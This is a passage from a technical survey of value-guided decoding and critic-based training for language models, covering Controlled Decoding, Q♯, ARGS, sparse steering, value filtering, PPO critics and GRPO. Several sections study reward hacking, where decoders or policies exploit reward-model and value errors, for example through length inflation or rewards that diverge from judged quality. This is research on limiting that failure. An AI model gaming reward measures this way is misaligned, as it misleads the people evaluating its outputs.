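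The best values of α were between about 0.1 and 0.2 in tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets, and the main experiments all used 0.1. When Berdoz and colleagues ran beam search on the log-ratio with a much stricter α of 0.7, the reward fell rapidly as they added beams. They call this failure beam collapse and compare it to over-optimization. They fixed it by using the log-ratio only where the next token was uncertain, meaning that the entropy of the model's probabilities exceeded a threshold, and following the DPO model elsewhere. Wider beams then improved the reward. A perfect value function would not need such a restriction, so the collapse suggests that the log-ratios are unreliable where the next token is nearly certain.

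Forty people also made 502 pairwise judgments of answers from the 3-billion-parameter model trained on Skywork. The table shows the Elo ratings computed from these judgments alongside the rewards from the main experiment for the same model size and dataset.

| Decoder | Average reward | Human Elo | AAD's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAD | 13.71 | 1610 | – |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 10.03 | 1513 | 70.8% |
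| Best of 2 | 9.04 | 1416 | 73.5% |
| Greedy DPO | 8.45 | 1524 | 58.7% |
| Greedy, reference model | 7.93 | 1436 | 71.7% |

People preferred AAD to every alternative, but its lead over greedy DPO is uncertain. If each of the four comparisons had about 125 judgments, the 95% interval for the 58.7% would run from 50% to 67%. Best-of-2 sampling earned a higher reward than greedy DPO but the lowest human rating of all, and emulated fine-tuning gained 1.6 points of reward over greedy DPO with no gain in human rating. Some of the reward these decoders add may therefore not reflect real quality, and the same could be true of AAD's larger gain.

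Training on AAD's answers helped for only one round. Berdoz and colleagues trained again with DPO, using AAD's answers as preferred and ordinary samples as rejected. On UltraFeedback and Argilla, the best models after one round beat the original under all three decoders tested. After a second round, the models did no better than the original with greedy decoding and worse with best-of-2 sampling and AAD. AAD's win rate against its own first version fell to 36.7% on UltraFeedback and 14.9% on Argilla.

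AAD also gave mixed results with models trained by PPO against a learned reward model. It raised the reward over greedy decoding from 2.09 to 4.46 on Argilla and from 1.79 to 2.68 on Nectar, but lowered it from 7.22 to 3.02 on Skywork. Berdoz and colleagues explain that AAD relies on a gap between the two models' probabilities, which PPO doesn't preserve. In the exact theory, though, PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy, so the log-ratio should be an advantage in both cases. The failure must therefore come from how far the trained policy is from that optimum. PPO may already have exploited errors in its reward model, and choosing the largest log-ratio may have amplified them. Emulated fine-tuning, which amplifies the same ratio, also scored below greedy decoding on Skywork, at 3.48. Best-of-2 sampling, which only chooses between answers sampled from the PPO model, raised the reward there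 to 10.4.

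## Decoding guided by a separately trained value model

Developers can train a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer, without changing the language model's weights. They sample answers from the reference policy π_ref and score each finished answer with a reward model or a set of rules. The value model learns to predict that score from each prefix, meaning the prompt plus the answer up to some token. During decoding, the value model rates possible continuations, and the decoder favours those with high ratings.

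### FUDGE and Controlled Decoding

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, wanted text with a chosen attribute, such as a formal style. They trained a classifier to estimate P(a|s), the probability that a text beginning with the prefix s will have attribute a once it is finished. Each labelled text supplies one training example per prefix, all with the label of the finished text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the next token x, given that the finished text has the attribute, is

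P(x | s, a) ∝ P(x | s) P(a | s followed by x).

The decoder multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the classifier's and rescales the results so they add up to one. To save time, Yang and Klein did this only for the 200 most likely tokens.

One test of FUDGE was to complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The second line had to have ten syllables in the right rhythm, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. Three small classifiers, one for each requirement, guided GPT-2 Medium. The unguided model never met all three requirements, and a fine-tuned version met them 21% of the time. FUDGE met them 44% of the time, about the same as Shakespeare's own lines (45%) under the automatic checker. In one line that had to rhyme with "fear", the word "clear" would have fit after seven syllables, but the decoder wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the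 tenth. Guidance made the text somewhat less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 44 to 71.

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea from yes-or-no attributes to numerical rewards. Their value model estimates V(s), the average final reward if π_ref writes the rest of the answer. The decoder samples the next token from

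π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp( λ V(s′) ),

where s′ is the text with token a appended. This is the same adjustment that ILQL makes to the logits, with a differently trained value.

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the value model in two ways: CD-FUDGE uses Monte Carlo regression, and CD-Q bootstraps. The CD-Q target is the value model's own estimate for each possible next token, averaged with the probabilities of π_ref. Averaging, unlike taking a maximum, does not favour overestimated tokens, but errors in later values still pass back to earlier ones. CD-Q can also learn from recorded answers that π_ref did not generate.

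The decoder can also use the same value model to choose among blocks of text, much as chunk-level search does with DPO log-ratios. It samples K continuations of M tokens each from π_ref, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats until the answer ends.

### What the guiding number estimates

Mudgal and colleagues proved that their token rule is optimal for the problem in which the decoder adjusts only the next token and π_ref generates the rest. In practice the decoder adjusts the later tokens too, so the average reward under π_ref is the wrong value for the full KL-penalized problem.

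Suppose that prefix A always leads to a reward of 1, while prefix B leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the soft value of A is also 1, but the soft value of B is

0.5 × log( 0.5 exp(0/0.5) + 0.5 exp(2/0.5) ) = 1.66.

Prefix B has a higher soft value because a guided decoder can usually avoid the bad ending. If π_ref is equally likely to write either prefix, a decoder guided by averages picks each half the time, while the exact policy picks B 79% of the time. After B, both decoders reach the better ending 98% of the time. The expected reward is 1.48 with averages and 1.76 under the exact policy. The soft value approaches the average reward as guidance weakens. For large β, it is approximately the average reward plus the reward's variance divided by 2β, so B's soft value is only 1.05 at β = 10.

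FUDGE also uses an average, but it solves its problem exactly. Suppose a finished text has a reward of zero if it has the attribute and minus infinity if it doesn't. Then exp(R/β) is 1 or 0, its average over completions of s is P(a|s), and the soft value is β log P(a|s). Dividing the soft value by β and exponentiating gives P(a|s), the probability that FUDGE multiplies by. Controlled Decoding is not exact because it puts an average reward in the exponent.

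Other methods guide the decoder with different quantities. The last two columns of the table show their values for the example at β = 0.5.

| Method | What the guiding number estimates | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled Decoding, Value Augmented Sampling | Average reward if π_ref finishes the text | 1 | 1 |
| Q♯ | Soft value | 1 | 1.66 |
| Tree search with a PPO value model | Average reward, less KL penalties, if the PPO policy finishes the text | 1 | 1.66 |
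| Transfer Q* | Reward of an ending sampled from an aligned model | 1 | 2, rarely 0 |
| ARGS | Reward model's score for the unfinished text | undetermined | undetermined |
| GenARM | Reward credited to the next token alone | undetermined | undetermined |

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Q♯* that Value Augmented Sampling has the same flaw as Controlled Decoding. Both fit the average reward under π_ref by squared-error regression on a fixed dataset.

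A decoder can also reuse PPO's value network to search ahead. Monte Carlo tree search extends promising continuations, scores each new one with the value network, and averages the scores for each candidate next token. The figure of 1.66 assumes that PPO has reached the exact optimum at β = 0.5 and that the value network includes the KL penalties. If the search starts from the PPO policy, it counts the reward twice, because the policy's probabilities already include the value. This has the same effect as a smaller β. Mudgal and colleagues limited their own search to one step because looking further ahead with a large model takes too much computation.

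Transfer Q* avoids training a value model. For each candidate token, a language model completes the response and an ordinary reward model scores the result. A model already aligned with the target reward can write the completions if one is available. Otherwise, the method needs a second reward model to correct for the mismatch between the model writing them and the target reward. A single sampled completion gives a noisy estimate of a token's value, and generating one for every candidate takes a lot of compute.

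ARGS applies the reward model directly to the unfinished text, without accounting for how it might end. GenARM trains a reward model that splits an answer's reward among its tokens, and its decoder uses the next token's share. As with DPO, preferences between complete answers determine only the total reward, so the model could assign most of it to an answer's last words and give the decoder little guidance at the start.

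### Learning the soft value with Q♯

Q♯, published at NeurIPS 2025, estimates the soft value without bootstrapping. Because appending a token leads to exactly one new text, substituting the soft backup into itself until the text ends gives

V(s) = β log E_ref[ exp(R/β) | s ],

where the average runs over the ways that π_ref might finish the text. Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the whole distribution of final rewards from each prefix. They then compute the soft value from that distribution. The network does not depend on β, so one trained copy works at any guidance strength.

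For maths problems, where an answer is right (1) or wrong (0), the distribution is determined by p, the probability that the answer is right. The decoder multiplies a token's probability by 1 − p + p exp(1/β), whereas Controlled Decoding multiplies it by exp(p/β). The two multipliers behave very differently at β = 0.1.

| Chance of a correct answer, p | Multiplier in Controlled Decoding | Multiplier in Q♯ |
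|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 221 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 11,014 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 22,026 |

Controlled Decoding gives a token that is certain to succeed 148 times the weight of one with an even chance, while Q♯ gives it twice the weight. Q♯ mainly separates tokens with a small chance of success from tokens with none. That is correct if the estimates are right, but falsely estimating a 1% chance for a token that cannot succeed multiplies its weight by 221.

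As β shrinks, the Q♯ multiplier becomes proportional to p, which is the FUDGE rule. The exact policy's KL divergence from π_ref then never exceeds the negative logarithm of π_ref's success rate, so it is at most 0.69 nats on a problem that π_ref solves half the time. Controlled Decoding has no such bound, because at small β it takes the token with the highest average reward at every step, however unlikely that token is under π_ref.

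Q♯ also trains on its own decoder's output. In each round, the guided decoder writes up to a random position, π_ref finishes the answer, and the network trains on the resulting reward at every prefix after the switch. If the decoder reaches a prefix because the network's estimate for it was too high, the next round supplies the reward that actually follows. Zhou and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure converges to the optimal policy if the network can represent the true reward distribution.

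They tested Q♯ with a 1-billion-parameter value model at β = 0.1. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and the MATH test has 500 competition problems. The "averages" columns show results for guidance by average reward, as in Controlled Decoding. All accuracies are for a single sampled answer.

| Language model and test | Accuracy, unguided | Accuracy, averages | Accuracy, Q♯ | KL, averages | KL, Q♯ |
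|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The two forms of guidance differ little in accuracy, by at most 11 problems out of 500 on MATH, but Q♯ has less than half the KL divergence of average-based guidance in every case. The gains are real improvements because the score measures whether the final answer is correct and is not a learned reward. When Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance on GSM8K, the KL divergence of average-based guidance grew very quickly and its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ was more stable.

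On validation problems for the 8-billion-parameter models, predicting the distribution beat squared-error regression by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH. A second round of data collection added about one point on each. The small value model also raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter value model raised it to 64.1%.

In one synthetic task, the model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given end point, but pretraining had taught it to choose the first step at random. Guidance by average values and guidance by soft values both corrected this almost completely. REINFORCE did no better than random choice, and DPO's accuracy was zero because it lowered the probability of both correct and incorrect paths.

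### Tokens, blocks and whole answers

The same Q♯ network can also score finished answers. Selecting the highest-scoring of eight unguided answers gave an accuracy of 85.9% on GSM8K with Llama 3 and 54.0% on MATH with Llama 3.1, far higher than with a single guided answer. Selecting from eight guided answers gave 86.0% and 54.0%, so token-level guidance added almost nothing to this selection. However, guidance alone requires generating only one answer.

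Mudgal and colleagues compared token, block and whole-answer selection with small PaLM 2 models. They first used answer length as the reward, so the reward and the goal were the same. Token-level guidance gave more reward for a given KL divergence than PPO or DPO, and choosing among blocks with CD-Q did better still. With K = 6 candidates per block, CD-Q matched best-of-50 sampling in both length and KL divergence while generating roughly an eighth as much text. This is plausible given the bound of Beirami and colleagues. Best-of-50 can diverge by up to 2.9 nats and best-of-6 by up to 0.96 nats per block, so three blocks can diverge about as much as one best-of-50 answer.

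The results were weaker for helpful and harmless dialogue, where a larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Token-level guidance improved little on the trained baselines. Block selection improved substantially but did not match best-of-N sampling at the same divergence. Longer blocks generally did better, up to the tested maximum of 32 tokens.

One possible explanation is that the value models are inaccurate. On finished answers, the reward model agreed with human preferences 70.9% of the time, but both value models did so only about 63% of the time. Ranking unfinished answers is presumably harder. Two candidate tokens often have similar true values, while two 32-token blocks can differ a lot, so an error of the same size changes more choices between tokens than between blocks.

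As in chunk-level search, longer blocks limit how far the text can move from π_ref. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) aims to raise the lowest of several rewards. On 1,024 dialogue prompts, choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens at a time earned a higher lowest reward than best-of-16 sampling with 256-token answers. But 16 successive choices among four blocks can produce up to 10.2 nats of divergence from π_ref, compared with 1.8 nats for best-of-16. The blockwise decoder used fewer samples, but the comparison didn't match the two methods' divergence, so it doesn't contradict the finding that longer blocks are better at equal divergence.

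Block selection can also show the user the first block after M tokens, whereas best-of-N sampling has to finish every answer first. Mudgal and colleagues also used their value model with larger PaLM 2 models it had not been trained with, where it performed about as well as best-of-N sampling. Block selection with K = 8 on a DPO model gave the same result as K = 32 on the original model, at a divergence of about 5 nats.

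Their helpfulness value model also made answers longer. When they added a penalty to keep the length constant, the win rate fell, so part of the measured improvement came with the extra length. Adding length is a common way to exploit reward models and automatic judges, though longer answers are not necessarily worse.

### Reward models on unfinished text

ARGS is simple to set up because it needs only an existing reward model. At each step, the decoder appends each of the most likely tokens to the text in turn, scores the result with the reward model, and adds the score times a weight w to the token's logit. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, reported an average reward 19.56% above greedy decoding, and GPT-4 judged the ARGS answers better or equal in 64.33% of comparisons. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time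 Alignment* (2026) used ARGS as a baseline with 25 candidate tokens, setting w to 1.0 for dialogue and 0.5 for tests of safety and knowledge.

A reward model trained on complete answers may score partial ones incorrectly. It might mark a good answer down for being incomplete, or score an opening highly even though the rest of the answer turns out worse. Later comparisons suggest that this matters. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models …*, tested ARGS with three language models, two reward models and two datasets. In all twelve combinations, its reward was 1.6 to 10.2 points lower than that of best-of-N sampling. They attribute this to ARGS using a whole-answer reward model to choose tokens. The comparison favoured best-of-N, which drew 1,024 answers per prompt. RE-Control, which uses a trained value function to adjust the model's internal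 representations, beat ARGS in nine of the twelve cases but also never matched best-of-N.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares guidance methods when each steers every token. The test set was 100 harmful requests from HEx-PHI, where a good answer is a safe one, and 100 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval. The numbers are average scores from a reward model that did not guide any of the decoders.

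| Language model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, per-token loss | Value model, aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

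ARGS and Transfer Q* made the answers somewhat safer but less helpful, and ARGS made Qwen3's answers drastically less helpful. The trained value models improved both safety and helpfulness. The comparison is not quite even, because the value models learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, while ARGS and Transfer Q* used reward models as small as the language models. All of these reward models, including the judge, belong to the Skywork family, so they may share errors.

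### The aggregate loss

The two value models in the table differ only in how Hu and colleagues trained them. The per-token loss is Monte Carlo regression,

(1/T) Σ_t ( V(s_t) − R )²,

where T is the number of tokens and R the final reward. The aggregate loss moves the average inside the square:

( (1/T) Σ_t V(s_t) − R )².

With the per-token loss, the predictions were nearly constant after the first few tokens of an answer, which gives a decoder little basis for choosing between tokens. The new loss requires only the average of the predictions to match the reward, so the value can differ from one token to the next.

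Monte Carlo regression learns the average reward that follows each prefix if it has enough data, so the constant predictions are a failure of the trained networks, not of the loss. The aggregate loss doesn't guarantee this. In the lecture example, "Not bad." has three tokens and a reward of 0.8. Predictions of 0, 0 and 2.4 fit the loss exactly because they average 0.8. Predicting 0 for every token but the last can fit every other answer in the same way, but it gives every opening a value of 0. What the network learns therefore depends on how it generalizes, and the evidence for the aggregate loss is empirical.

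Hu and colleagues inserted faults into 200 unseen answers per dataset and checked whether the value dropped there. When they put the phrase "Banana elephant purple." halfway through answers from a general chat dataset, the Qwen3 model trained with the aggregate loss rated it 4.8 standard deviations below the rest of the answer, compared with 1.3 for the model trained with the per-token loss. When the phrase came at the very start, the per-token model showed the larger drop (5.2 against 2.1). Across all fault types, the aggregate models rated between 84% and 93% of the damaged passages at least one standard deviation below the rest. A decoder selects tokens that the value model overrates, and these may look nothing like the planted faults.

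### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Rating ten candidate tokens at every step with a value model as large as the language model takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Hu and colleagues reduced this by using the value model only at steps where the entropy of the next-token probabilities exceeds a threshold. Wider beams improved Alignment-Aware Decoding only when it used a similar rule.

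The best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% matched best-of-8 sampling and required about two extra model passes per token. Steering the same share of tokens chosen at random did worse. Steering only the first tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests, where the early tokens determine whether the model refuses, but not on ordinary instructions. When every token was steered, stronger guidance lowered both Qwen3 models' AlpacaEval scores. Steering fewer tokens allowed stronger guidance.

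Hu and colleagues checked the reward model's scores by having GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for AlpacaEval, with 100 prompts per model.

| Language model | Judge | No guidance | Every token | Uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Reward model | 2.55 | 4.16 | 6.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-4o | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | Reward model | 2.39 | 9.70 | 11.07 |
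| Qwen3 4B | GPT-4o | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Reward model | −12.50 | 1.54 | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4o | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Hu and colleagues take the agreement between their two judges, a reward model and GPT-4o, as evidence against reward hacking. But for Qwen3 4B, steering every token raised the reward by 7.3 points and GPT-4o's rating by 0.01. The reward gain looks like exploitation of errors shared by the value model and the judging reward model, although GPT-4o may also be insensitive to real improvements. Steering only the uncertain tokens raised both scores. On harmful requests, either kind of steering produced large gains in both scores.

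At matched quality, adding sparse steering to best-of-N sampling cut sampling time from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3 1.7B and from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds for Qwen3 4B. Memory use roughly doubled because the value model runs alongside the language model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that low-entropy tokens can still matter. If a model gives a harmful next word a probability close to 1, for example, the rule leaves that word alone.

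### Filtering tokens below a threshold

Reweighting by exp(λV) gives a token more probability the higher its estimated value, so a very large overestimate can raise its probability greatly. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses the value only to decide which tokens to allow. Its V(s) is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the base model continues from s. The decoder excludes every token that would bring this probability below a threshold c and keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the rest. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any next-token distribution that excludes those tokens.

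An overrated token gains much less under this rule. Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and half of the remaining probability belongs to tokens below the threshold. The filter raises the token's probability to at most about 1 in 5,000, however high its estimated value.

The filter may also interrupt answers that would have turned out safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues bound how often this happens. Under the base model, V goes up and down from token to token, but its expected change is zero because it already averages over everything that the model might write next. An answer that ends safely therefore seldom passes through a very low value. If p is the probability that the base model answers a prompt safely, at most

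( c/(1 − c) ) × ( (1 − p)/p )

of its safe answers ever fall below c. For several prompts, the bound is an average over them. With p = 0.9, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 2.8% of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%.

The guarantee assumes exact values. With learned values, Einbinder and colleagues chose the threshold using a held-out set of safe answers, and the measured rate of needless interventions was close to the target. They also compared how value errors affect a single token choice under each rule. If no estimate is off by more than η, the exponential rule can shift up to tanh(λη/2) of the probability to different tokens, or 46% for λ = 10 and η = 0.1. Errors affect the filter only if they move a value across the threshold. The filter is therefore more robust than the exponential rule when few tokens have values near the threshold, but can be less robust when many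 do.

The value model is a small three-layer network that reads the language model's internal state, so this method does not need a second language model. The decoder samples several candidates and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value, which again favors candidates whose values the model overestimates.

In tests with 500 prompts per dataset, at the same level of safety, the filter kept answers closer to the base model's than Controlled Decoding and ARGS did. Its balance between safety and helpfulness was similar or better. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model both labelled the training answers and judged the results, so the value model may have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

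Einbinder and colleagues then added random noise to the value estimates. The table shows the share of harmless answers without noise and with noise twice as large as the normal variation of the values.

| Dataset | Base model | Filter, no noise | Filter, noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
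| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, but the test is weak evidence of how noise affects Controlled Decoding. Controlled Decoding ran at λ = 0.2, and because the values are probabilities, it could change the relative weight of two tokens by a factor of at most about 1.2, which left little benefit for noise to remove. The noise was also random, whereas the errors that matter most during decoding systematically favour particular tokens.

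### Choosing the guidance strength

A decoder can limit how much it exploits any value model's errors by selecting less strongly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies this for whole answers, where a decoder draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and at very large λ it is best-of-N sampling. The paper proves that for best-of-N and a family of similar methods, the true reward either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, the paper calls the strength at the peak the hacking threshold.

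For a fixed n, the threshold is the λ at which the score and the true reward have zero covariance among the answers the decoder picks. Below it, higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so stronger selection helps. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this threshold from a sample of answers that have both a score and a true reward. The true rewards can come, for example, from a stronger reward model that would take too much compute to run on every answer.

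One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarization prompt. The researchers made the score equal to the true reward except for the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When this affected only the top 5%, choosing λ well gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N sampling once n reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, which served as the true reward, and mislabelled a quarter of the training pairs. The true reward then often rose and later fell as n grew, and tuning λ kept it at its peak. Where the small model's scores always conflicted with the true reward, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

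A similar condition holds for a single token choice. With π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(λ Q̂(s,a)), and with the rest of the decoding held fixed, increasing λ changes the expected true value at the rate

Cov_π( Q(s,a), Q̂(s,a) ).

Stronger guidance helps while the estimated and true values have positive covariance over the tokens the decoder is likely to pick, and hurts once that covariance turns negative. In the earlier example with normal errors and equal true values, the covariance is zero at every guidance strength, so guidance only adds divergence. The covariance also varies by position, so a single λ for the whole answer will be too strong at some tokens and too weak at others. This may partly explain why steering only the uncertain tokens works better than steering all of them.

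## Policies trained with token-level values

Value-guided decoding runs a value model at every token. Training can instead build the same information into the language model's weights, so the trained policy doesn't need the value model to generate text. But over many updates, the policy can also learn to write text that the value estimates overrate. The size of this risk depends on whether training only compares outcomes with the estimates or rewards the policy for raising the estimates.

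### The critic in PPO

PPO alternates between writing and learning. The current policy writes a batch of answers, and a reward model or a checking program gives each one a score at its last token. A second network, the critic, reads the text up to each token and predicts the score. It often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an output head that produces one number, and it learns by Monte Carlo regression or from partly bootstrapped targets. The policy's weights then move in the direction

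Σ_t Â_t ∇ log π(a_t|s_t),

which makes a token more likely if its estimated advantage Â_t is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also clips the update, so that the policy gains nothing from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one round.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes Â_t from the critic's predictions V and the rewards r. For text, where later rewards count in full, the one-step change in the prediction is

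δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and GAE adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

Â_t = δ_t + κ δ_{t+1} + κ² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter κ, which the literature writes as λ, lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to guidance strength. At κ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − V(s_t), the actual score minus the critic's prediction. At κ = 0 only V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) remains, so the estimate for every token except the last depends only on the critic's predictions.

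### Noise from the baseline, bias from bootstrapping

At κ = 1 the critic is only a baseline. Its prediction V(s_t) does not depend on which token the policy picks next, so an error of size b changes the average gradient by

b Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, note that an imperfect baseline leaves the gradient unbiased but can make it noisier. The policy also gains nothing by steering towards text that the critic overrates, since a high prediction lowers the advantages of the tokens that follow it.

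With κ below 1, the prediction for the next state depends on the chosen token, and its errors favour some tokens over others. In the lecture example, suppose the critic is right everywhere except after "Not", where it predicts 0.6 instead of 0.2. The table gives the average advantage of each opening word under the reference policy.

| κ | "Very" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
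| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

At κ = 0, training makes the worse opening more likely. The next batch contains more answers that begin with "Not", and their low scores correct the critic's error.

Setting κ = 0.95 seems safe for a three-token answer but not for a long one. If the critic overrates each of the next 50 states by the same amount, 92% of that amount enters the advantage. In a 100-token answer, the actual score has a weight of only 0.6% in the first token's advantage. One remedy is to raise κ with the answer's length H by setting κ = 1 − 1/(αH), which keeps the actual score's weight at the first token near exp(−1/α) at any length.

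### How accurate are the critics?

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) measured the accuracy of PPO's critics. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters to solve maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. They counted a critic's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of this share. With the larger model on competition problems, the share of correct predictions started low and reached only about 65% by the end of training. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising and promising ones as hopeless.

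The critic was worse at ranking alternatives. For most of training, it identified the best of five possible next steps, sampled from the same point, about as often as chance. Yet explained variance, the usual check on a critic, was high at 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Problems differ greatly in difficulty, so a critic can probably score well on this measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't compare two steps in the same solution. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it does better on early steps because they resemble the training data closely enough for memorization to work.

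VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled completions. At each reasoning step, it has the current policy finish the solution nine times and averages the scores to estimate the value. This is possible because a language model can resume from any partial text. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the value after the step minus the value before it. Many steps had an advantage close to zero.

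VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods with both models on two sets of problems. On competition problems, PPO needed 9 times as many updates as VinePPO to reach PPO's best accuracy with the small model, and 2.8 times as many with the large one. It also took 3.0 times as much computing time with the small model and 1.5 times as much with the large one. The PPO runs used κ = 1, the best value the researchers tried, so the critic served only as a baseline. Its errors therefore slowed PPO mainly by making the gradient noisier, rather than by pulling the policy towards text the critic scored too highly.

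### Training without a critic

Dropping a critic loses little if the critic can barely rank the alternatives. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group average estimates the value of the prompt but not of any later point in the answer. Because training uses no learned value function, the policy has no value errors to exploit, though it can still exploit a flawed reward.

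Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, report that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. Developers cited the critic's memory use, its unreliable values and the simplicity of training without it. In the VinePPO experiments, the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model took up 112 gigabytes, including its optimizer's data. Another difficulty, according to *GRPO-λ* (2025), is that developers often start the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score answers rather than predict the reward the current policy will earn.

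GRPO's group average can't fully explain why training without a critic works, because PPO and even plain REINFORCE also do unexpectedly well on language models (*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, 2026).

### The return of learned critics

Several 2026 papers reintroduce critics, mostly with safeguards. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of a critic's explained variance reliably predicts whether the critic helps or hurts. A negative value means the critic predicts worse than a constant would. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that, as models grow, generative critics, which generate their estimates as text, fit a fixed value function better than critics that output a number directly.

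Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't have, such as the correct answer. The gradient stays unbiased as long as this information does not depend on the token being judged, which rules out later tokens and the score of the policy's own answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with κ = 1, so any gain had to come from less noise. Training with the informed critic gave the highest reward in all four comparisons. It helped most on Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid and no longer had to work out whether a partly filled one could be completed. On a task about predicting program behaviour, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, and the informed one beat both. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose TETHER, which mixes the group average with the critic's prediction and puts more weight on whichever predicts the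 scores better.

Wei and colleagues explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Averaging over more answers removes noise from a gradient but not bias. They describe each method by c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one, and ν, its noise relative to the size of that average gradient. With B answers per update, the expected cosine between the actual update and the true gradient is about

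c / √(1 + ν/B).

In an invented example, PPO has c = 0.6 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000. With 64 answers, PPO's update has a cosine of 0.37 and GRPO's has 0.22. The two cosines are equal at 620 answers, and with 4,096 answers GRPO's is higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.59 for PPO.

The researchers tested this account in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size and the weight of the actual score in the first token's advantage, where a low weight means heavy reliance on the critic. PPO generally performed better at small batch sizes. The table shows the results for larger batches.

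| Weight of the actual score | Maths problems, 3B model | Computer terminal tasks, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 answers | not tested |
| 0.14 | level from 1,024 answers | level at 2,048 answers |
| 0.51 | level from 256 answers | level at 2,048 answers |

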